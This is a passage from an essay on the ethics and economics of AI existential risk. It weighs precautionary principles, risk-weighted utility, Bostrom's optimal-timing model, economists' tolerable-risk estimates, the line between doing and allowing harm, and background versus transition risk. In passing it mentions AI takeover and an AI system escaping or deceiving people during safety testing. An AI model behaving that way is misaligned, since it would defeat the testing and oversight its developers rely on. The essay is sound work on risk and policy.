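Finally, the threat must be realistic. Hopster reports that the philosopher Henry Shue calls this an "anti-paranoia requirement". In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler went to court because he feared that a new particle collider in Europe would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben notes that most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none declared it impossible. If a threat only had to be possible, Gardiner's principle could have justified stopping the collider.

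David Resnik suggests that a threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as an analogy with past events, even if it is very improbable. An AI catastrophe probably meets this standard, because Häggström's argument draws on general features of intelligence and many researchers in the field take the danger seriously. The strongest objection is Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that nobody can test the prediction. Sunstein also gives a reason for caution about such judgements. Earlier writers applied maximin to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and he thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

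Even if AI meets every condition, the principle may not be much help. Sunstein observes that people should obviously pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that many decision rules agree with maximin in Gardiner's easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices. Most of the dispute about AI concerns precautions of that kind.

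### Can precaution forbid everything?

Governments have adopted precautionary principles for cases where taking precautions means giving something up. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It says people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

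Sunstein's best-known objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that precautions have risks of their own, so a principle that forbids every risky step also forbids the precautions. Continuing to develop AI might lead to a takeover, while stopping might leave humanity without the means to end a pandemic. If a possible catastrophe is enough to rule out an option, the principle forbids both.

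Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but finds it attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. He also suggests that maximin might lead to a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which would support strong precautions, including against AI, when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign a probability to the worst case. Restricting the principle to catastrophes makes it much less likely to forbid everything, since most options don't threaten one, but it would still give no answer when every option threatens a catastrophe.

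Steel tries to solve this problem by requiring precautions to be proportionate to the threat, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that supports it doesn't also forbid it. It is efficient if no less burdensome precaution passes the same test. A minimum standard of evidence wouldn't be enough by itself, because the evidence that the precaution is dangerous might meet that standard too.

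A rule against anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe would forbid both AI and a ban on AI, since either could possibly cause one. A different rule might call for a pause whenever there is a serious scientific case that an activity could permanently end humanity's prospects. This rule would support a five-year pause in building the most powerful systems, unless there were an equally serious case that the pause itself would end humanity's prospects. Pausing only that work would then be preferable to shutting down every chatbot because it would be more efficient.

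Steel's approach avoids paralysis, but it lets people adjust the rule until they get the answer they want. If the rule covered any harm that kills millions, someone could argue that a pause would also kill millions by delaying medical cures. A defender of the pause has to explain why the rule should cover the permanent loss of humanity's future but not millions of separate deaths. Parfit and Torres would disagree about whether there is a good explanation.

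### Giving the worst outcome extra weight

People can be cautious even when they know the probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes caution about unknown probabilities from the view that worse outcomes deserve extra attention. Lara Buchak has developed that view into a theory called risk-weighted expected utility, where "utility" means how good an outcome is.

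Pettigrew imagines a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has a higher expected value, 50, but choosing the certain 49 still seems rational. Expected value theory can't explain this, because it weights each outcome only by its probability.

Buchak's calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p). Here p is the probability of doing at least that well, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less, so the worst outcome counts for more.

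If an AI system has a 95% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 5% chance of one worth 0, its expected value is 95. With the weighting r(p) = p², its score is 0.95² × 100, or 90.25. If the status quo is worth 92, a developer who goes by expected value should release the system, but one who uses this weighting should not.

This is much milder caution than maximin, which would prefer a status quo worth 1. With r(p) = p², a 1% chance of disaster gets a weight of 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. If r is a power of p, that limit raises the weight of a 1% disaster only to about 2.6%. Buchak's theory can therefore reverse a close decision, but it won't usually stop a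 developer who expects the benefits to be far larger than the risk.

Pettigrew considers an objection to the theory. Suppose the birdwatcher gets a second choice, between 49 new species and a gamble that gives her 100 exactly when the first gamble gives her none. If she makes each choice separately, she takes the safe option twice and sees 98 species, although taking both gambles would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices beforehand, she can plan for them together and take both gambles. A developer facing a series of releases would also have to plan for them together.

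### When the worst outcome is survival

Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew's model includes four possible futures for humanity: a long and wonderful one, a middling one, a very short one, and a long and miserable one, perhaps under a small ruling class. He assumes the miserable future is exactly as bad as the wonderful one is good.

Pettigrew gives the wonderful future a one in a million chance and the miserable one a one in a billion chance. With r(p) = p², the wonderful future's weight falls to one in a trillion, while the miserable future's weight rises to about two in a billion. The miserable future then counts 2,000 times as much as the wonderful one, although it is 1,000 times less likely. Pettigrew concludes that a risk-averse utilitarian who can shift these probabilities only slightly should give money to a charity that promotes a peaceful end to humanity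 rather than one that tries to secure a long and happy future.

Few people will accept this, and Pettigrew says in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that he is agnostic about what to conclude from it. The result depends heavily on his assumption that the charity would lower the probabilities of the wonderful, middling and miserable futures by the same tiny amount. Because the middling future is almost a billion times more likely than the miserable one, that reduction removes a fifth of the miserable future's probability and hardly any of the middling one's. On the same figures, certain extinction would score far worse than humanity's present prospects.

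Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that people who fear a miserable future could work against permanent dictatorship instead of hastening extinction. They also doubt that everyone would agree to stop having children, so hastening extinction would probably require violence, which could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's argument therefore doesn't support a developer who risks killing everyone. But it does show that extinction isn't always the worst outcome to guard against, so a developer also has to avoid a future that people survive but can't escape.

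### Whose attitude to risk?

Even if people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, it doesn't follow that a bold developer may gamble with everyone else's lives. Buchak argues that when people choose for someone whose attitude to risk they don't know, they should use the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would give a tolerable result either way. She says we should normally use ice if we don't know the acquaintance's attitude to risk.

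Pettigrew thinks this gives the most cautious attitude too much power, but he agrees that cautious people should get extra weight when others may be harmed. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader can't consult them before starting a dangerous stretch. Although five would go on and three would turn back, he thinks the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's simpler explanation is that people shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They point out that a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who consents, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. This seems right, and it means the case against gambling with other people's lives doesn't depend on Buchak's theory.

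Mogensen identifies another problem with applying one risk attitude to a whole group. Suppose two people each have a life worth 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so anyone who applies risk weighting to total welfare will toss the coin. But if both people use r(p) = p², the toss is worth only 0.25 × 11, or 2.75, to each, and both would refuse it. Mogensen argues that respecting people's attitudes to risk means looking at each person's prospects separately. Pettigrew's method applies one attitude to total welfare, so it can override what everyone affected would choose.

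Judging a gamble person by person doesn't work for future generations, because our choices affect who will exist. Mogensen argues that a person who exists in only some outcomes has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate how good the gamble is for them. He knows of no principle that respects people's attitudes to risk and also gives acceptable results when the population can change.

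This difficulty doesn't arise for the eight billion people already alive. If a system would replace each person's status quo, worth 92, with the gamble that scored 95 by expected value and 90.25 by Buchak's rule, a risk-neutral developer would want to release it. People who used r(p) = p² would rather keep the status quo. Under Buchak's principle, the developer would need evidence that the people affected were less risk-averse than that before releasing the system.

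## Do the deaths that delay would allow justify the risk?

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. If superintelligence could prevent those deaths, delaying it by a month might allow about five million deaths. Anyone who wants developers to wait has to take these deaths into account.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery instead of Russian roulette, the popular comparison. Someone who stops playing roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will soon die anyway. Everyone now alive will likewise die within decades unless someone finds a way to stop ageing, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could find one.

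### The break-even risk

His simplest calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If new treatments restored everyone to youthful health, death rates might stay at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

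Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula also allows for better as well as longer lives. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

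*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If each later year were twice as good, the limit in the 60-year case would rise from 33% to 67%.

The arithmetic is right, and the limits on acceptable risk are high because the possible gain is so large. If every year counts equally, a person who could gain 1,360 years and lose only 40 should accept very poor odds.

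### The best time to launch

A patient may postpone an operation in the hope that surgeons will get better at it. In the same way, developers could use a delay to make superintelligence safer, although people would go on dying in the meantime. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage every year and that people die at a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. It is then worth waiting until the risk has fallen to

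(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress. Beyond that point, more people would die during another year's wait than the extra safety would save on average.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, which makes *r* about 0.051. The formula gives a risk of 0.0243/0.0763, or about 32%, and the risk takes 8.8 years to fall that far. The table shows how the answer changes with the speed of safety progress.

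| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The best delay is longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast, because very slow progress makes waiting achieve too little to be worthwhile, and very fast progress soon makes the risk small. If the risk starts below the level in the formula, the best delay is zero, so with progress of 5% a year developers should immediately launch a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone.

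The best delay also depends on how people value future years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay in the 5% example grows from 8.8 years to 15.3, because most of the extra centuries lie far in the future while the danger is close. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay shrinks to 5.7 years, because waiting means missing better years.

Bostrom also considers people who would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. For them, an extra year is worth less when they already expect many. With a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, the best delay is usually longer, but the limit in the launch-or-never case falls only from 97% to about 93%.

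The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a delay. At 2.5%, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the total is 62 million, or just under 0.8%. With that lower rate in the formula, developers should wait until the risk is about 12%, which would take 28 years. That overestimates the best delay, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay would still be far longer than 8.8 years.

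### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate either. Until superintelligence is possible, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once developers have a system ready to deploy, researchers can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months after that, followed by about a year of fast progress and then a long slowdown.

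A month's delay would therefore improve safety the most just after developers reach the capability. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. In some, it is also best to speed up development beforehand. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

A pause at that stage would also let developers act on what they learned. In one version of the model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each safety test 20% of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, because it will fail repeatedly, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

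This plan depends on developers being willing to stop when their system is most valuable, and Bostrom acknowledges that tests are useful only if decision-makers act on the results. It also assumes that the main danger comes from deployment. If the system could escape or deceive people during testing, hurrying to the testing stage would make the danger arrive sooner.

Bostrom is more worried about pauses that go wrong. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Work might also move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they don't show that attempting a pause would make matters worse.

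### What the calculation leaves out

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of later generations for future work. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy in his simplest model. It is not a claim that anyone may impose such a risk, although readers could take it as one because his table headings call these limits "acceptable AI-risk".

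Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom argue for a conclusion and then, if anyone calls it reckless, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a catastrophe might come before they publish the rest. Philosophers often examine one view at a time, and much of Bostrom's earlier work was about future generations. Still, a policymaker who read only this paper would see only part of the argument.

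The calculation also ignores how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each, much as Systems A and B had the same expected number of deaths. Hardly anyone would accept that plan. A defender of the calculation could reply that the gamble is fairer, or that selecting people to kill is worse than letting technology advance. But the calculation omits both considerations, and if they are reasons to reject the plan, they might also be reasons to reject the gamble.

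Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the poor, the old and the sick are among those with less to lose. He considers the opposite view that about 70 years is a full life and more adds little, which would mean that the young have the most to lose and developers should wait much longer. He rejects this view, arguing that people tire of old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

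This argument assumes that the poor would get the treatments. If only one person in ten got them, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. A launch at that risk would expose the other nine in ten to a 77% chance of death without the prospect of any extra years.

### Children, parents and strangers

People care about more than how long and how well they live. Häggström objects that Bostrom's analysis measures well-being and mostly ignores what people want, such as a future for humanity. Bostrom considers love between relatives, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier launch for hers.

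Concern for later generations doesn't cancel out in this way, because people who don't exist yet can't want an early launch for the sake of anyone now alive. Even a little such concern makes a large difference. In the original 5% example, waiting 8.8 years gives people a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%.

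On an impersonal view, the loss of all later generations could matter far more than the lives of everyone now alive. But someone who holds a person-affecting view may also want humanity to continue, just as a person without children may want their language or city to survive. Bostrom's results therefore depend both on leaving out people who may never exist and on a narrow account of people's interests.

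### Wealth instead of years

Economists have asked how much risk people should accept for the sake of wealth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but has a 1% chance each year of ending human existence. He says that he made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. People should keep the system running as long as

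*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk, *g* is the growth in consumption and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Once *v* reaches 10, they should switch the system off.

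How long people should run the system depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the system for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should switch the system off at once in both cases, because the loss would be 12% and the gain still only 10%.

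A curvature of 2 also limits how good life can get. On Jones's scale, death scores 0, an average American life scores 6 and a life of infinite wealth scores 7. Even infinite wealth could therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI system that takes control of the economy and either kills everyone at once or raises growth from 1.75% a year to as much as 40%. They ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity would accept. The table shows their results for 30% growth when the planner values each year 3% less than the one before. The last column repeats their calculation with Jones's value of a year of life.

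| Curvature of utility | Highest risk worth taking, Growiec and Prettner | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table has a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%. They prefer curvatures above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support, and conclude that the world is spending far too little on making AI safe.

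Curvature makes a large difference in both columns, but the tiny risks in the middle column also depend on people today consuming about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death, a ratio implied by the results. That ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption with a curvature of 1.5, and about 47,000 with a curvature of 2. Jones's figure of 6 is much closer to the value people place on their lives when they accept dangerous work for higher pay. His figure still doesn't make an 8% risk of extinction acceptable, because these calculations, like Bostrom's, leave out consent and fairness.

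Jones also explains why economists' limits can be so much lower than Bostrom's. Extra money soon loses its value to people who are already comfortable, but Jones writes that longer life is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. If AI greatly reduced the death rate, large risks could be worth taking even with a high curvature. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends much more on whether AI would extend people's lives than on whether it would make them rich.

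### How certain are the benefits?

Nobody has measured the probability that superintelligence would cure ageing or the probability that it would kill everyone. Both predictions concern a system that nobody has built. It would be inconsistent to dismiss extinction as speculation while treating a 1,400-year lifespan as a reliable forecast.

Bostrom's simplest calculation is surprisingly insensitive to doubts about the cure. Suppose a successful launch has only a 1% chance of giving people 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves them with the usual 40. Their life expectancy after a successful launch would be 53.6 years, so the calculation would still favor launching at any risk of extinction below about 25%. As with the mugger's threat to kill 10²⁰ people, an enormous number outweighs its small probability, which is a reason to distrust the method when the benefits are both huge and uncertain.

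Doctors might also learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. Bostrom accepts that this would greatly change the best date. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon fall by 90%, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than they would face in a ten-year wait today. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The more likely it is, the fewer deaths we should expect a delay to cause.

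Counting lives instead of years gives a lower estimate of the harm from delay. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, a one-year delay would allow 62 million deaths, which is the expected number from a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. Even on this very hopeful assumption, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by a full percentage point would save more lives than it lost. If superintelligence had only a 50% chance of preventing those deaths, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

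### Killing and letting die

All these calculations treat a death that AI causes as equal to a death that AI would have prevented, but many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In "Killing and Letting Die" (1984), Philippa Foot imagines rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. If someone elsewhere also needs help, the rescuers may leave that person to die to reach the five. But if someone is trapped on the road, they may not drive over that person, even though in both cases one person would die and five would live. Foot explains the difference by saying that the right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than the right to be helped.

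Warren Quinn defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm in "Actions, Intentions, and Consequences" (1989). He argues that people's bodies and lives would not really be their own if others were permitted to destroy them whenever that did more good. He also counts some cases in which a person only lets a machine run as doing harm. In one example, passengers on a rescue train could stop it before it runs over a trapped man, but they let it continue because they want it to reach five others. Quinn counts their part in the man's death as doing harm. On his account, a company that let an AI system keep working for its benefits couldn't escape responsibility by saying that the system did the killing.

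Fiona Woollard's *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) adds that the distinction protects people in two ways. Others may not damage what belongs to them, and they don't have to give it up every time someone else needs it. Without the second protection, strangers could claim almost anything a person had whenever they needed it.

In *The Limits of Morality* (1989), Shelly Kagan argues that defenders of the distinction between doing and allowing harm have not found a way to draw it that both fits people's judgements and explains why it matters. For example, a doctor who switches off a dying patient's ventilator seems to let the patient die, while an enemy who sneaks in and presses the same switch seems to kill the patient. Kagan also asks why morality should forbid harming someone even when doing so would prevent more harm of the same kind. People who die for lack of help lose as much as those who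 are killed.

James Rachels makes a related point with two cases in "Active and Passive Euthanasia" (1975). One man drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and the man watches him drown. The second man seems no better than the first. Yet Kagan himself warned in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) that a factor may matter in one case and not in another, so these cases can't show that the distinction between killing and letting die never matters. Foot's rescuers are a better guide to AI than Rachels's two men, because most developers want to save people.

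Kagan is right that the line between causing harm and allowing it is hard to draw, but giving it up would let a surgeon kill one healthy person to provide organs for two others. Few people can accept that, so it is reasonable to give the distinction some weight. If that weight is only a multiplier, it may not change Bostrom's conclusion. Counting a loss the developer causes as five times as bad as an equal loss it fails to prevent lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 33% to 9% in the 60-year case, but only from 97% to 87% in the 1,400-year case. Foot and Quinn treat the distinction as a restriction on what people may do to one another, which makes much more difference than a multiplier.

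### Building, abstaining and forbidding

A company that builds superintelligence and causes a catastrophe has killed people, even if it meant to save them. The comparison with surgery makes this charge less serious, because a surgeon endangers the same person she is trying to help. Apart from Häggström's objection about consent, the comparison fits people who are already dying, but not a healthy child who can safely wait. By launching early, the company would risk the child's life to save other people sooner, much as Foot's rescuers would if they drove dangerously close to someone on the road.

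Rescuers may impose some risk on others, as a speeding ambulance does. But an ambulance driver may not take a 10% chance of killing everyone in a town, however many patients are waiting. Similarly, an AI company may not ignore the people it endangers just because others are dying and need help.

A company that abstains from risky AI development at most lets people die of cancer or old age; it does not kill them. Letting them die can still be a grave wrong, as it would be if the company had a safe, finished cure and refused to release it. But a company that has only a dangerous route to a possible cure is more like a rescuer who can reach drowning people only by driving over someone else. It does nothing wrong by abstaining, particularly if it puts its researchers to work on safer medical tools.

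A state that forbids companies to build superintelligence interferes with others who might save lives. If a bystander holds back a man who is swimming out to save a drowning child, the bystander is partly responsible for the child's death in a way that other people on the beach are not. Matthew Hanser's "Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People from Being Saved" (1999) treats such interference as a third category alongside killing and letting die. A dying patient therefore has a stronger complaint against a government that bans the work than against a company that decides not to do it.

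The complaint is not decisive, because a bystander is justified in stopping a rescuer whose speedboat would run over a crowd of swimmers. Governments already keep untested drugs off the market, even though some patients die whom those drugs might have saved. A ban on superintelligence is in one respect easier to justify, because superintelligence could kill people who wanted nothing to do with it, whereas an untested drug mainly endangers the patients who choose to take it.

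But a government that blocks a possible rescue should have good evidence of the danger and block no more than it has to, which is another reason to limit a ban to the most powerful systems. It could also spend more on research into ageing. It should review the ban as the evidence changes, because some of the people who die during the ban might have lived if it had ended sooner.

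## Can AI's risk be justified by other dangers it might remove?

Banning superintelligence carries risk too, because superintelligence might remove some of the other dangers that could destroy humanity, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new bioweapons and help countries avoid war. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also argues that safe and powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes.

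The argument that AI might remove other dangers appeals even to people who care only about humanity's survival, unlike the argument about deaths from disease and old age. It works only if AI would remove more danger than it adds.

### A yearly risk and a one-off risk

Suppose a town in a valley has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a flood that would kill everyone. Engineers can build a dam that would end the floods, but it has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting when they first fill it. In the first year, the dam is ten times as dangerous as the river, but over a century it is much safer, because the river has nearly a 10% chance of destroying the town in that time.

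The flood is a background risk, which accumulates for as long as people live with it. Filling the dam is a transition risk, which people take once to reach a safer state. The town should build the dam eventually, but not necessarily now. If two more years of research would halve the chance of a burst, waiting would add about 0.2 percentage points of flood risk but remove 0.5 percentage points of dam risk.

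Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarises, applied this reasoning to superintelligence. In the model, a successful launch permanently secures humanity's future and a failed one kills everyone. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good outcome, so deaths from ordinary causes before launch don't count.

Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *p*(*t*) the transition risk if developers launch after *t* years. Humanity has to survive the wait and then the launch, and the chance of doing both is

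e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of *h*. It raises the second at a rate equal to the yearly fall in *p* divided by (1 − *p*). Waiting therefore pays as long as

(yearly fall in *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) > *h*.

Suppose *p*, the probability that launching AI causes a catastrophe, starts at 10% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first it falls by one percentage point a year, so waiting is worthwhile if the annual background risk is below about 1.1% (0.01 ÷ 0.9). Waiting is clearly worthwhile at a background risk of 0.1%, but at 1% it is barely worthwhile and soon stops being so. In general, when *p* falls at a constant rate *r* and the annual background risk is *h*, developers should launch once *p* reaches *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

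| Yearly background risk | Best wait | Transition risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 46 years | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 1% |
| 0.3% | 12 years | 3% |
| 1% | About 1 year | 9% |
| 2% | None | 10% |

Developers who misjudge the background risk could choose a launch date that lowers humanity's chance of survival. If the risk is 0.1% a year, launching after one year gives a 91% chance of survival, compared with 97% after a 23-year wait. If the risk is 1% a year, launching after one year gives a 90% chance, compared with 79% after a 23-year wait.

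Background risk also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch an AI system once the transition risk fell to 9%. Humanity as a whole, facing a background risk of 0.1% a year, should wait until the transition risk fell to 1%. Safety research could then backfire. If it cut the transition risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch a system it would otherwise have held back, exposing everyone to the 8% risk.

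### How dangerous is the world without AI?

The best-known estimates of background risk come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The table draws on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* and, for the pandemic figures, on *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020).

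| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

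The dangers other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. With that figure in Binder's model, the best wait in the example is about 24 years. On Ord's estimates, AI is slightly more dangerous than everything else in the table combined.

Ord said that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all the non-AI estimates were off by that much in the same direction, the best wait could be as short as 13 years or as long as 35. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* questions whether even the order of magnitude is reliable. Fodor's *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020) challenges Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics, and argues that accuracy matters because Ord's central claim is that this century is uniquely dangerous.

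The evidence is best for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes, because humanity has survived them for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that natural dangers have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. If these were the only background risk, developers in the example could wait about 90 years. Almost all of Ord's 9% comes from things people do or might do, and more than half comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" categories, where the evidence is weakest.

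In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that nuclear risk has risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen, partly because people have reduced the danger: countries now expect to emit less carbon than in the worst scenarios. Scientists have also become more confident that the climate won't respond to carbon as strongly as they had feared. If they are right, part of the danger was never there. Developers who launched a dangerous system to escape some other background risk might likewise learn later that the risk had been much smaller than they thought.

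### Ten million years or a few

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) took an impersonal view and estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if only ten billion biological humans lived around an average star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives.

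Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise the number of worthwhile lives should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. He therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

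The ten-million-year figure compares the lives lost through delay with the lives lost through extinction, but leaves out background risk during the delay. At Ord's rate of 0.09% a year, about 11 years of waiting would cancel a one-percentage-point gain in safety, if AI would otherwise have removed that background risk. The impersonal view therefore favours minimising total risk, which could mean launching AI sooner if the world without it were dangerous enough.

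Bostrom's 2026 paper answers a different question from *Astronomical Waste* because it considers only people who are already alive. Its verdict seems very different, with break-even risks as high as 97% and best delays that are mostly under ten years. *Astronomical Waste* had already said that someone who considers only people now alive should give more weight to speed, since those people would benefit from advanced technology only if it arrived soon.

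Bostrom's 2026 rule for when to launch AI compares safety progress with each person's yearly chance of dying, which he sets at 2.5%, while Binder's compares it with humanity's yearly chance of extinction. If the transition risk falls by about 10% a year, developers following Bostrom's rule should launch when it reaches about 19%. Under Binder's rule, they should wait until it reaches about 1% if the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year.

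Someone who cares about both people alive today and later generations has to combine these answers. In what appears to be his reply to online critics, Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as one group in a "moral parliament", where competing moral views bargain. That would stop trillions of possible lives from automatically outweighing everyone now alive, but it leaves open how many seats each view should get.

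### Getting through the danger faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that people who care about humanity's survival should usually want faster technological progress. They start from the idea of a "time of perils", a period in which humanity can destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to protect itself. If the danger depends on what technology exists, halting progress would leave humanity facing the same risk every year until a catastrophe happened. Faster progress would shorten the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology.

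They also give an economic reason to expect the danger to pass. If Jones is right that richer people care more about staying alive, they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. Some economists think pollution follows a similar path, rising as a country industrialises and falling once its people can afford clean air.

In one example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of catastrophe of just over 1% from the jump itself would cancel that gain.

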